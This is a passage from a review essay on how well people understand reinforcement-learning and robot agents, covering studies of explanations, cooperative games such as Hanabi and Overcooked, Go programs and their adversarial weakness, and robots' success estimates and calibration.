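All these methods use the researchers' formula to choose what people see. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) instead lets users ask for clips themselves. A user fills in menus to describe how a clip should begin and end, and can add a condition for what happens in between. For example, the user can ask for clips in which a car starts behind another vehicle in lane 1 and finishes in lane 4. The program translates the request into temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, and searches recordings of the agent for matches. The menus for a motorway simulation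 allow 30,000 different queries.

The researchers first tested whether people without training in logic could use the system. Forty participants matched queries to clips or written descriptions. On four of the six multiple-choice questions, about 90 per cent chose correctly, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Most mistakes came from confusing positions such as "behind" and "in front of", or from ignoring the condition about the middle of the clip. The experiment did not test whether participants understood the agent.

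A second experiment gave 13 graduate students a faulty agent to diagnose. The researchers made it by combining two policies trained with reinforcement learning. The car drove normally until it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen, then tried to hit other vehicles. Participants saw two videos of the fault and suggested what might trigger it. To investigate further, eight could query the agent and five watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips.

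Four of the eight people with queries identified the exact trigger by the end, compared with one of the five with summaries. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 with queries and fell from 2.0 to 1.4 with summaries. The groups are too small for a firm conclusion, and the scoring changed. At first, people could list several possible triggers and earn 2 points if the right one was among them, but at the end they had to choose one.

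How participants investigated is more informative than their scores. Six of the eight who could make queries revised their first idea, and four of those six improved on it. Only one of the five with summaries revised theirs. Three of the five rejected the correct trigger in favour of a broader answer that was only partly right. One said that even 100 videos would not help "because I need to refute". The clips HIGHLIGHTS-DIV picked tended to be close to a crash and did not always include the event that had set off the fault.

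Someone who thinks that the second lane causes the fault can ask for clips of the car in that lane with no other vehicle below it. This kind of test would have exposed the CoinRun agent if users could move the coin, but *ASQ-IT* can find only situations that the agent has already met. The researchers also think that queries may take unnecessary effort for someone who wants only a general impression, so they suggest starting with a summary and following up with queries.

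### Naming an agent's reward

The clearest test of whether people can work out an agent's goal is the Ms. Pacman experiment by Towers and colleagues. The same 100 people saw four kinds of explanation, including the written description of the agent's next action discussed in the first section.

The researchers used DQN to train the four agents for 10 million steps each. One agent earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost half a point for every step it stayed alive. In each question, participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation and chose among the four goals. They answered four questions for each kind of explanation and rated their confidence in every answer. In the table, an answer counts as confident if the participant chose "confident" or "very confident".

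| Explanation | Correct answers | Confident answers | Confident answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps, in words and a chart | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Next action, in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |
| *Expected from guessing* | *25%* | | |

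The video was the only explanation that helped with every goal. Accuracy ranged from 40.5 per cent for the agent that ate dots to 69.3 per cent for the one that ate energy pills and ghosts. The video is effectively a policy summary with one clip, since it lets people watch the agent play. Towers and colleagues did not test an ordinary clip, so it is unclear whether finding a similar situation added anything.

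The second-best result is weaker than it looks. Only the agent that was trying to lose a life had negative rewards, so people could identify it from a minus sign. They identified it correctly 50.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the other three agents combined. Anyone who understood the chart could also rule out "lose a life" whenever the rewards were positive, and would then have a one in three chance of guessing correctly. The explanation therefore seems to have revealed little about the other three goals. People also misidentified the agent that was trying to lose a life about half the time, despite the minus sign, which suggests that many did not understand the chart.

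Participants who saw descriptions of the next action chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers, although it was correct for only a quarter of the questions. They identified the survival agent 46.5 per cent of the time, but someone who picked "survive" at random that often would be right about that agent 36 per cent of the time. Only about a third of the "survive" answers were correct, and accuracy for the other three agents was about 23 per cent. Towers and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to believe that an agent wants to survive or eat dots than that it wants to die.

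Poor results with a single action are unsurprising, because even the ideal observer in the worked example of inverse planning needed several moves to recognise an agent that was trying to lose a life.

The saliency maps seem to have led people to wrong answers. For each of the four agents, people most often chose a goal that the agent did not have. When the agent was trying to lose a life, for example, 37 answers were "eat dots", and no other goal received more than 25. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people think matter for a given goal differ from the parts a neural network uses.

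Participants were often confident when they were wrong. They were confident in 54 per cent of all their answers, but only 38 per cent of those were correct. With the video, accuracy generally rose with confidence, from 31 per cent for "unconfident" answers to 60 per cent for "very confident" ones. The "very unconfident" answers did not fit this pattern, but there were only five of them. With descriptions of the next action, only 21 per cent of the 48 "very confident" answers were correct, a lower rate than at any other level of confidence.

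People's overall ratings were also a poor guide to which explanation worked. Participants rated how well each explanation helped them understand the agent's goal. They gave the video an average of 3.56 out of 5 and the description of the next action 3.50, although they were almost twice as accurate with the video as with the description. They gave the chart of expected rewards the lowest rating, 3.01, even though it ranked second for accuracy.

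Towers and colleagues list several weaknesses in their experiment. Each explanation had only four questions, so one wrong answer changed a participant's score by 25 percentage points. Some participants reported that the survey or the explanations confused them, and the researchers did not check whether people were paying attention after the introduction. The agents also made some moves that, to a human, did not seem to suit their goals. Better instructions and better-trained agents might therefore have produced higher scores.

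### Whether the earlier studies agree

Towers and colleagues state that people in their own study, in Septon and colleagues' study and in *GANterfactual-RL* performed poorly despite high confidence, and that people's ratings had little or no correlation with their accuracy. The original papers support only part of this claim.

Septon and colleagues asked participants how confident they were, and the average was above the middle of the scale. But people with reward bars did fairly well, and the paper doesn't report whether individuals' confidence correlated with their accuracy. Towers and colleagues also describe the task in Septon's study as choosing the better of two agents, but participants compared two kinds of reward for the same agent. *GANterfactual-RL* reports satisfaction instead of confidence, and it doesn't report a correlation with accuracy either.

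In both papers, the explanations that worked best were not the ones people rated highest. In Septon and colleagues' studies, reward bars improved people's answers but did not make them more confident or satisfied than policy summaries did. In *GANterfactual-RL*, people without pictures scored lowest, yet they were significantly more satisfied than people who saw the older kind of picture. These results are group averages. The evidence that individuals were overconfident comes from Towers and colleagues' own experiment.

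## What people learn by playing with or against learned agents

Someone who plays with an agent, unlike a spectator, can test ideas about it. A player who suspects that a partner is waiting for an ingredient can hand it over and see what happens. Players also have a reason to understand the agent, since they lose points, and sometimes money, when they misjudge it. But most studies of play record only the score and players' opinions of the agent, and neither shows directly whether players can predict what the agent will do.

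### A partner with its own conventions

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players can see their partner's cards but not their own. They take turns to play a card, discard one or give a hint, which points out every card of one colour or number in the partner's hand. The team builds five stacks of cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Hints are scarce, so experienced players infer more from them than their literal meaning. For example, they may take a hint about a single card to mean that the card is safe to play.

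Agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves also develop conventions, but other players don't know them. One such agent averaged 24 points with its copies and only 3 with unfamiliar agents. A training method called Other-Play is meant to prevent this by shuffling the colours between the two copies, so that they can't develop a convention such as "red" meaning "discard".

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared an agent trained with Other-Play, a reinforcement learning method, to SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. Each of the 29 participants played three games with each partner without knowing which was which. They rated the partner after every game and compared the two at the end.

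The researchers expected the learned agent to score higher than SmartBot and be more popular. The two agents' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), and people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, thought it was the better player and felt they understood it better. Novices rated the two similarly after each game, but experienced players rated the learned agent much lower. Three people scored 24 in a game with the learned agent, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the learned agent and 35 with SmartBot.

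Siu and colleagues attribute the gap between scores and preferences to the way people play Hanabi. Other-Play assumes a partner trained for the same purpose, whereas people usually agree on conventions beforehand and review their games afterwards. Other-Play also leaves some private conventions in place. Shuffling colours rules out "red means discard", but some Other-Play agents still use a hint of any colour to tell their partner to discard the fifth card. A person who reads that hint in the usual way may play the wrong card. Experts have more such habits to unlearn, which may be why they disliked the agent most.

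When the agent ignored several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some people gave up on working with the agent and then reported a low mental workload, which would look like a benefit on a questionnaire but was a sign of frustration.

The participants said which partner they understood better but weren't asked to predict its moves, and the experiment had only one agent of each type. Siu, Peña and colleagues later tested eight Hanabi agents with 241 people (*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, 2025), and some learned agents were among the best rated. The earlier result is therefore better evidence about that particular agent than about learned partners in general. Team scores again predicted ratings only weakly.

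### Judging a partner's motives

Hanabi partners share a score, so they have no reason to doubt each other's motives. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) uses a game in which partners can take advantage of each other. In Coins, two players of different colours collect coins in a small room. A player gets 1 point for every coin they take, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. If both players grab everything, about half the coins they take will be the other player's colour, and their gains and losses will roughly cancel out.

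The researchers used A2C, the reinforcement learning method from the StarCraft experiment, to train agents in self-play. Selfish agents maximised their own reward and never learned to leave the other player's coins alone. Prosocial agents aimed for a balance between their own reward and their partner's, and they did learn to leave those coins alone. The researchers also made a clumsy version of each type by replacing half its moves at random, which gave them four agents in total.

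In the first two studies, 200 people played 12 one-minute rounds, rated each partner and compared the agents in pairs. They earned money for points, with bonuses averaging about $7. People rated the prosocial agents as much warmer and better-intentioned than the selfish ones, and the steady agents as more competent than the clumsy ones. In a third study, 301 people each played a single round with one agent, and their ratings followed the same pattern.

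A minute of play was therefore enough for people to notice a difference in what the agents had learned to maximise. Spectators in Towers and colleagues' Ms. Pacman experiment were far worse at identifying an agent's reward, but they had to choose among four goals and had nothing at stake. In Coins, the difference between the agents' goals directly affected the player's own score.

People used these impressions to choose partners. After playing a round with an agent, participants in the third study could play the next round with the same agent or alone. Ratings of warmth and competence together explained about 24 per cent of the variation in their choices, compared with 10 per cent for participants' scores. This was due to warmth, as perceived competence had no significant effect. In the first two studies, people tended to prefer agents that seemed less competent, after accounting for warmth.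 McKee and colleagues had not expected this. One possible reason is that a skilful selfish partner takes more of a player's coins than a clumsy one does.

The players' comments attributed motives to the agents that the agents' rewards didn't justify. One wrote of a selfish agent, "They were being hateful and mean to me". The agent gained nothing from the player's losses, but it had no reason to avoid causing them. Someone who believed it was hateful would correctly expect it to take their coins, but might also expect it to go out of its way to harm them.

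### Scores and preferences in a shared kitchen

Much of the research on learned partners uses Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) describes the research version, in which two players put onions in a pot, fetch a dish and serve the soup, earning 20 points as a team for each serving. The players have to divide the work and avoid bumping into each other. Agents that had trained only with other AI agents failed badly when researchers first paired them with people in 2019. Developers have since trained agents with more varied partners or with models of human play.

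Scores and preferences often agree in this game. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 59 people played with agents trained in ordinary self-play and with agents trained by a newer method. Teams with the newer agents scored significantly higher in all but one kitchen, and people also preferred the newer agents in all but one. Such agreement is natural when one agent is clearly worse, because a partner who keeps getting in the way both lowers the score and annoys people. The two measures conflicted in the Hanabi study, but the partners compared there had similar scores.

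Many recent experiments give people little chance to learn a partner's habits. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), 40 people played six rounds, each with a different agent. The participants in *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) had 16 partners in 16 rounds, and the 73 in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) played one game with each of six types of agent. These brief pairings suit the researchers' purpose of finding agents that work well with strangers, but they also mean that the results mostly concern first impressions.

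In the 2026 study, people rated statements such as "The agent was consistent in its actions" and "The agent frequently got in my way". Another study, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), added a behavioural measure, the number of collisions per soup delivered. This comes closer to measuring understanding than the ratings do, because avoiding a collision requires some idea of where the partner is going. But either player can cause or avoid a collision, so a low count may only mean that the agent is good at keeping out of the way.

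A high score need not involve much cooperation either. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a ring-shaped kitchen where the efficient method is to pass ingredients across the central counter. When a person tried this with a publicly available agent, trained by reinforcement learning with simulated human partners, the agent stood still for about 80 per cent of the rest of the game and the team scored nothing.

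By playing with the agent repeatedly, the researchers worked out that its convention was for both players to walk clockwise around the ring, each carrying their own ingredients. A person who did the same could score 40 points with it. However, the person could use this knowledge only by adopting a worse strategy.

### Teammates with readable policies

An agent could also show its partner how it decides. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested this in the building game Minecraft in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*. Their agent followed small decision trees that the researchers designed by hand to stand in for a readable learned policy. In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions whenever it paused. Both a short status message and the full tree helped them understand the agent's decisions, and the tree also helped them predict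 what it would do (p < 0.05).

People who played with the agent did not reliably get those benefits. In the second experiment, 30 people each built a house with the agent, which gathered materials for them. The researchers divided the players into 17 experts and 13 novices by how fast they had built the house alone. Novices finished sooner with status messages than with no explanation, but the tree did not help them. Experts took longer when they had explanations. Yet players overall rated the agent with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the agent without explanations. The groups were small, but the difference between the two experiments makes sense because players, unlike spectators, had to look away from their work to read the tree.

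In their 2024 study, Paleja and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train decision trees for two Overcooked kitchens. They then removed redundant branches, which left only two or three possible outcomes in each tree. Fifty people, in five groups of ten, played four rounds in each kitchen.

| Group | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|
| Editable tree | The player could see and change the agent's tree |
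| Retrained tree | The agent trained for up to five minutes on a model of the player, who then saw the new tree |
| Visible tree | The player saw the tree, which stayed the same |
| Hidden tree | The player saw nothing, and the agent used the same fixed tree |
| Neural network | The player saw nothing, and the agent used a fixed network trained with varied partners |

The fairest test of readability compares play with the tree visible and play with it hidden, because the agent was the same in both conditions. Seeing the tree did not directly improve scores. The trees were very small, so complexity probably wasn't the reason. Players may have already learned as much from the first round as they could have learned from the tree, or they may have understood their weak partner but been unable to make up for its weaknesses.

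In one kitchen, teams with an editable tree scored significantly higher than teams with a fixed one, and players familiar with decision trees improved more. None of the groups there came near the 408 points that two simple programs earned by sharing ingredients. In the other kitchen, the neural network was the best partner, but it was already the stronger player before being paired with people. In the first kitchen, it averaged 295 points with its training partner, compared with 171 for the tree. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would work better with a readable partner of equal skill.

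*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) studied a learned agent that announced its intentions during the game. One part of the agent, trained by reinforcement learning in self-play, chose subtasks such as fetching an onion, and an existing policy carried them out. Of 38 players, 14 read messages such as "I'm going to pick up an onion", 10 heard them spoken and 14 received no messages.

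Announcements did not significantly affect scores, which averaged 114 points with them and 125 without. Players with announcements improved faster, by 9.3 points a game compared with 4.6, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.087). The researchers suggest that explanations may help people adapt. But if the scores are averages over all four games, players with announcements would have started about 18 points behind and finished about 4 behind. They may have improved faster because the announcements distracted them at first.

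Spoken messages also weakened people's bond with the agent. People who heard the messages rated that bond 3.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.3 for people who read them and 4.7 for people with a silent partner. The agent chose its subtask again at every moment, so an announcement could be accurate when made and out of date a second later. One player noticed that it announced one thing "and then did B or C". The silent agent switched subtasks in the same way, but one of its partners wrote, "I think we became friends". That player's good opinion may have depended partly on not knowing which subtask the agent had chosen.

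### Whether practice improves a mental model

If people learn about an agent by playing with it, their mental models should become more accurate over time. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a word game. An agent called WordBot gave one-word hints, and the player tried to guess the target word. WordBot was a neural network trained first on data about which words people associate with each other, then improved through reinforcement learning. It could also use a database of common knowledge.

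Even WordBot's developers could not predict its behaviour from this design. The database contained plenty about Paris, including the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, but WordBot's hints for "Paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". The researchers had to study its hints to describe it accurately. They found, for example, that 35 per cent of its hints about places were bad, compared with 11 per cent for food and cooking.

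Eleven people first played while thinking aloud. Surprise was the most common theme in their remarks, as when one player received both "chill" and "hectic" as hints. Some players assumed a strange hint must be clever and they had missed the point, while others blamed WordBot at once. Players often changed their minds about how WordBot worked when they learned the answer. Hanabi and Overcooked don't reveal a partner's reasoning like this, so mistaken ideas may last longer in those games.

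In a larger online study, 89 people played either five or ten rounds and then answered questions about WordBot. Their answers did not differ significantly by number of rounds played, but did differ by how often they had won. Higher numbers in the table mean stronger agreement.

| Statement about WordBot | More successful players | Less successful players | What WordBot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adjusts its hints to wrong guesses | 3.9 | 4.6 | Rarely |
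| It remembers earlier rounds | 3.6 | 4.4 | Never |
| It gives many hints that are opposites | 3.5 | 4.6 | 11% of hints |

Gero and colleagues conclude that people who won more often had more accurate mental models. Understanding WordBot may have helped them win, but repeated losses may also have led other players to imagine a partner with a subtler strategy. The successful players' answers were close to neutral, and the researchers describe them as unsure or mildly doubtful about the first two statements, so they may have been less wrong without knowing much more. The study is also weak evidence that practice doesn't help, because five extra rounds is not much practice.

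The same difficulty affects any study that treats a rising score as a sign of understanding. Scores in the Hanabi experiment rose significantly from the first three games to the last three, even though everyone changed partners in between. People had probably learned, at least in part, how to play or how to use the interface. When the agent changes too, it is even harder to tell who has learned what. In one of Paleja and colleagues' kitchens, teams improved significantly when the agent retrained between rounds, but it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether the person had adapted to the agent or the agent to the person. The same problem arises when people play against physical robots.

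Researchers can separate understanding from skill by pausing the game and asking what the partner will do next, as in the first Minecraft experiment, but this interrupts play. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that the record of the game can also reveal what players believe. For instance, a cook who leaves an onion on the counter and walks away presumably expects the partner to collect it. Such evidence comes from what people do under pressure, but the cook might also have left the onion there by mistake.

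### Learning from programs that outplay everyone

The best Go and chess programs are much stronger than people, so it is clear that players should adapt to them. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself, reached a rating of 5,185, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, while no human player has passed 3,900. People study these programs to improve their own play.

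Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether they could directly teach people some of what AlphaZero had learned about chess through self-play. They searched its internal representations for concepts that were new to human chess but simple enough to teach, then taught them to four grandmasters using example positions. All four got better at solving positions that illustrated the concepts.

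A grandmaster who learns to find AlphaZero's moves has in effect learned to predict it in positions of that kind. Checking whether players can find the moves is a stricter test than asking people whether they understand a partner. But results from four of the world's strongest players show only that such teaching is possible, and some of their improvement may have come from practice. Weaker players might gain much less, because these four already knew almost everything else about the positions.

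Evidence from Go covers far more people. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose its 37th move against Lee Sedol. Since a free program of similar design became available in 2017, human moves have matched those of such programs much more often.

*Computers and chess masters* summarises several studies of how players' performance changed after the program's release. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of players' moves had been fairly stable until then, but rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Shin and colleagues used a natural experiment to check whether the program was the cause. Go players serving in the South Korean army, who had no access to it, did not improve significantly, while players with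 access did.

In a later study, Shin and colleagues (2023) found that people also began to play more novel moves, and that these moves were associated with better decisions. The programs may have freed players from tradition and encouraged them to invent strategies. Players could also have copied program moves that were new to human Go, which would explain why human play became more novel and more like the program's at the same time. Because someone can memorise an opening without knowing why it works, the decisive evidence would be how players respond when an opponent leaves the memorised sequence.

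### A weakness that players had missed

Go players studied the programs for years without learning where the programs were weak. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found a serious weakness in KataGo, a free program that had learned mainly through self-play. They used reinforcement learning to train another program to find positions that KataGo misjudged. This program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

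An adversarial agent beat the Go program KataGo without playing good Go. It drew KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save the stones. A human novice might see the danger, but such rings are rare in normal games, so training did little to prepare KataGo for them.

People could understand the trick once they had seen it. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the trick and used it to beat superhuman programs without help from a computer. The researcher was still far weaker than KataGo at Go overall, but knew something about KataGo that most professionals did not. Winning is good evidence of understanding in this case, because the researcher's skill at Go can't explain it.

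The weakness has been hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training the programs on examples of the trap, training them repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same ring. Memorising the original sequence of moves would therefore not be enough to beat some of the improved programs, but a player who understood that the programs misjudge rings would know what to try next.

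## Studies of robots with learned behaviour

Misjudging a robot can lead to injury or property damage, a risk that game-playing programs such as Go programs don't pose. Because of this risk, and because experiments with real robots are slow and expensive, many studies show people a simulated robot or a video of a real one. Only a few put people in the same room as the robot. Some of the robots in these studies learned from reward, but most of the recent ones learned from human demonstrations.

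### Simulated robots that explain their moves

In earlier experiments, people watched a simulated cleaning robot learn, or saw the critical states of a simulated car. *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022) examined how a robot should justify a single move. It used four robots that learned by reinforcement learning. Three were simulated: one crossed a grid, one moved through rooms to reach a table, and one was an arm that sorted objects by colour. The fourth was a real Nao, a small humanoid, which people saw on video doing the same task as the robot that moved through rooms.

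After each move, the robot answered a question such as "why did you move to the right?" It gave either the Q-value of the move (0.621, for example) or a probability of success (an 89.7 per cent chance of reaching the table, for example). People rated each answer from 0, "not at all useful", to 10, "extremely useful". The researchers recruited 228 people online and analysed answers from the 183 who had not rushed through the survey.

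| Self-rated knowledge of machine learning | Q-value | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Low (84 people) | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| High (22 people) | 7.33 | 8.36 |

The preference among non-experts was very clear and appeared with every robot, including the Nao. Non-experts also gave somewhat higher ratings to answers that compared the robot's move with another one. But the comparative and simple answers were about different moves, so the moves themselves could explain the difference in ratings.

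A percentage is easier to read than a Q-value, but it is useful only if it means what it appears to mean. One of the methods that Cruz and colleagues used comes from an earlier paper, *Explainable robotic systems* (2020), and calculates the probability from the Q-value itself:

probability of success ≈ ½ log₁₀(Q / R) + 1

R is the total reward for finishing the task, and the program limits the result to between 0 and 1. If R is 1, a Q-value of 0.621 becomes 0.897, the 89.7 per cent that people saw. The two answers therefore contained the same information in different forms.

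The formula can also be badly wrong. Suppose a robot is certain to succeed but has ten more moves to make after the current one. With a discount factor of 0.9, its Q-value is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the formula gives it only a 77 per cent chance of success. Now suppose another robot's next move has a 10 per cent chance of finishing the task and otherwise ends it with no reward. Its Q-value is 0.1, and the formula gives it a 50 per cent chance of success.

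People couldn't notice such errors, because they saw each robot make only two moves and never had to predict whether it would succeed. The real Nao's answers included the same figures as the simulated robot's, 0.621 and 89.7 per cent, which suggests they came from the simulation and not from trials with the Nao. The experiment is good evidence about how to word an explanation for non-experts, but it doesn't show that the explanations helped anyone understand a robot.

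### Judging a real robot from its record

A real robot's past results avoid this problem, because they are counts of what happened. In an online study published in February 2026, Sheidlower and colleagues examined how people interpret such a record. They recruited 112 people and excluded the 11 who did not finish or repeatedly failed checks on whether they had read the information.

The remaining 101 people judged robot arms on 16 household tasks, such as lifting the lid off a pan. The data and videos came from published evaluations of OpenVLA, Baku and the Multimodal Diffusion Transformer, three models that learned from demonstrations and can each do many tasks. The researchers used four kinds of information about a robot's performance. The last column shows how many people agreed at the end of the study that each kind was useful.

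| Information | Example for moving a bottle of tea to the fridge door | Found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate | The robot expects to succeed 1 time in 5 | 79% |
| Estimated failure | It may try to pick up the wrong object | 63% |
| Real success rate on a similar task | It succeeded 4 times in 5 | 84% |
| Real failure on a similar task | It grasped a can and then stopped | 71% |

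Each participant saw all 16 combinations of the four kinds once, including the one that showed none of them, each with a different task. Before the robot moved, participants rated how confident they were that it would succeed and how comfortable they would be with it doing the task at home. They then watched a video of a success or a failure, which the researchers picked at random with the odds set by the robot's real success rate.

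Every kind of information made people feel better informed, and success rates had a larger effect than descriptions of failures. High success rates also made people more comfortable and more willing to trust the robot to work alone, but descriptions of failures did neither. Those descriptions could still be useful. Someone who learns that a robot may drop a pan lid has no reason to feel more comfortable, but might stand close enough to catch it. The study didn't allow people to take such precautions.

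The researchers treated the confidence ratings as predictions. They counted "agree" or "strongly agree" as predicting success and every other answer, including "neutral", as predicting failure. Only the estimated success rate significantly improved accuracy. People who had it were right 61.9 per cent of the time.

A score of 61.9 per cent is low, because the robots' average success rate was about 66 per cent and someone who always predicted success would have done better. Someone who knew each task's success rate and always chose the likelier outcome would have been right about 76 per cent of the time. The scoring may explain part of the shortfall, since a person can think that success is more likely than not without being confident of it. The result therefore shows that an estimated success rate helps, but it probably doesn't measure how well people can predict with one.

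Showing participants the robot's real success rate on a similar task did not significantly improve their predictions, even though more people rated it useful than any other kind of information. This was probably because the similar tasks were a poor guide. Three lab members had matched the tasks by the skills they required, yet the success rates of matched tasks differed by 30 percentage points on average. For example, moving a can of soup to the fridge and moving a bottle of tea to the fridge door were each other's closest match, but the robot succeeded in four of five attempts at the first and one of five at the second. Nineteen participants said they relied on this information only if the tasks seemed similar enough.

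Even the direct success rates were uncertain, because for 11 of the 16 tasks they came from only five attempts. When a robot has succeeded in four of five attempts, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 28 to 99 per cent. People who see "80 per cent" may not realise how little evidence supports it.

### How well robots estimate their own success

In this study, Sheidlower and colleagues presented the real results for each task as the robot's own estimates, which ensured that the estimates were accurate. A robot in someone's home would have to produce the estimates itself, often for tasks it had never tried.

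Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested how accurately current models can estimate their chance of completing a task. These models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements for a robot. OpenVLA, for example, describes each movement with seven values and assigns a probability to each value it chooses. Zollo and Zemel used the average of these probabilities as the robot's confidence that it would complete the task. If four of the values have a probability of 0.9 and three have 0.7, the confidence is about 0.81.

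A robot is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds in 80 per cent of the attempts where its confidence is 80 per cent. Researchers measure its *calibration error* by grouping its attempts by confidence, then averaging the gap between confidence and success rate across the groups. For example, if a robot succeeds in 70 per cent of the attempts where its confidence is 90 per cent, and in 50 per cent of an equal number where its confidence is 60 per cent, the gaps are 20 and 10 percentage points, so its calibration error is 15 percentage points.

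Zollo and Zemel tested four models on simulated household tasks, with 500 attempts at each set of tasks. OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to be better calibrated on the sets where they succeeded more often, but UniVLA and NORA showed no such clear pattern. The measure reflects a model's confidence in its next movement, which training does not tie to finishing the task.

Calibration also changed during a task. In tests with OpenVLA, it improved sharply until about halfway through, then levelled off or worsened. After an irreversible mistake, a model can still assign high confidence to its next movement even though the task can no longer be completed. A person deciding whether to let a robot handle a vase needs the confidence estimate before the robot starts, when it is less reliable than halfway through.

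The researchers rephrased each instruction in 20 ways and averaged the resulting confidence, which reduced OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40 per cent. They also sketched a rule for stopping a robot when its confidence was unusually low and it was close to an object. In one example, the rule would have stopped the robot before it knocked over a wine bottle, but in another it would have interrupted an attempt that went on to succeed.

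Zollo and Zemel's results come only from simulation, because enough trials with a real robot would have cost too much. Neither of these two studies showed users estimates of this kind, so Sheidlower and colleagues' result shows only how people use accurate estimates. With estimates as unreliable as some in the two studies, people might do no better than with none.

### Explaining recorded behaviour

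Other studies have used recordings of real robots to explain how the robots work, not only to show how often they succeed. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) cites one of the best known, *A tale of two explanations* by Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019). Their robot learned from human demonstrations to open medicine bottles with safety caps. It combined a model of the forces on its hand with a model of the order of the steps, such as pushing before twisting.

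People watched the robot with different explanations, then rated their trust in it and predicted its actions. Real-time displays of its internal decisions raised trust more than a written summary did. The display that combined both models gave the best results for trust and prediction. The explanations that raised trust most did not always match the parts of the program that most helped the robot open bottles. A designer who shows people only the most reassuring part may therefore leave out what makes the robot succeed.

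Bauer, Thumm and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Graphs*, address a different audience: people who have to improve a robot and must work out why it fails. Their robot arm learned from demonstrations. A program divides recordings of its attempts into short segments, groups similar segments into behaviours and draws a diagram of how one behaviour leads to another. It then calculates:

success rate of a behaviour = successful attempts that included it ÷ all attempts that included it

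Suppose 40 attempts include grasping a bowl from the bottom shelf and 10 of them succeed. The diagram shows that behaviour as a large circle because it is common, and colours it reddish because only 25 per cent of those attempts succeeded. A red circle doesn't necessarily mark the cause of the failures, since the robot may have made its mistake earlier. Users can click on a circle to watch the attempts that included that behaviour.

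In the experiment, 18 people studied 60 attempts at each of three tasks: setting a table, preparing a tray and cooking. They saw one task as a behaviour graph and another as a collection of videos, and chose between the two formats for the third. For each task, they decided what kind of extra demonstrations the robot needed. In the table task, for example, the original demonstrations did not include a milk carton on the left of the shelf.

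The researchers could check these decisions unusually well because they had already collected 30 extra demonstrations for each option, retrained the robot and measured its new success rate. They scored each decision by how far the chosen option's success rate fell below that of the best option. For example, a person who chose an option that led to 70 per cent success when the best led to 80 per cent was 10 points short.

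| Outcome | Graph compared with videos | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived time pressure (0–100) | 26.1 points lower | 14.0 to 38.4 lower |
| Perceived effort (0–100) | 22.9 points lower | 7.8 to 37.7 lower |
| Confidence in the decision (0–100) | 2.5 points higher | 9.8 lower to 15.5 higher |
| Shortfall in the robot's success rate | 0.9 points higher | 6.1 lower to 8.5 higher |

The graph reduced time pressure by about 40 per cent and effort by 38 per cent. Of the 18 people, 16 chose it for their last task, but their decisions were no better with it. Bauer and colleagues conclude that the graph makes the analysis faster, but they report how rushed people felt rather than how long they took.

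The experiment shows that people can find an explanation much easier to use, and strongly prefer it, without making measurably better decisions. It does not prove that the two formats lead to equally good decisions, because the interval allows a difference of several percentage points either way. In the cooking task, none of the options made a significant difference, so hardly any decision there could be wrong. The saving in effort might matter more for a robot in regular use, which would produce hundreds of recordings, too many for anyone to watch.

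### Beside a real arm

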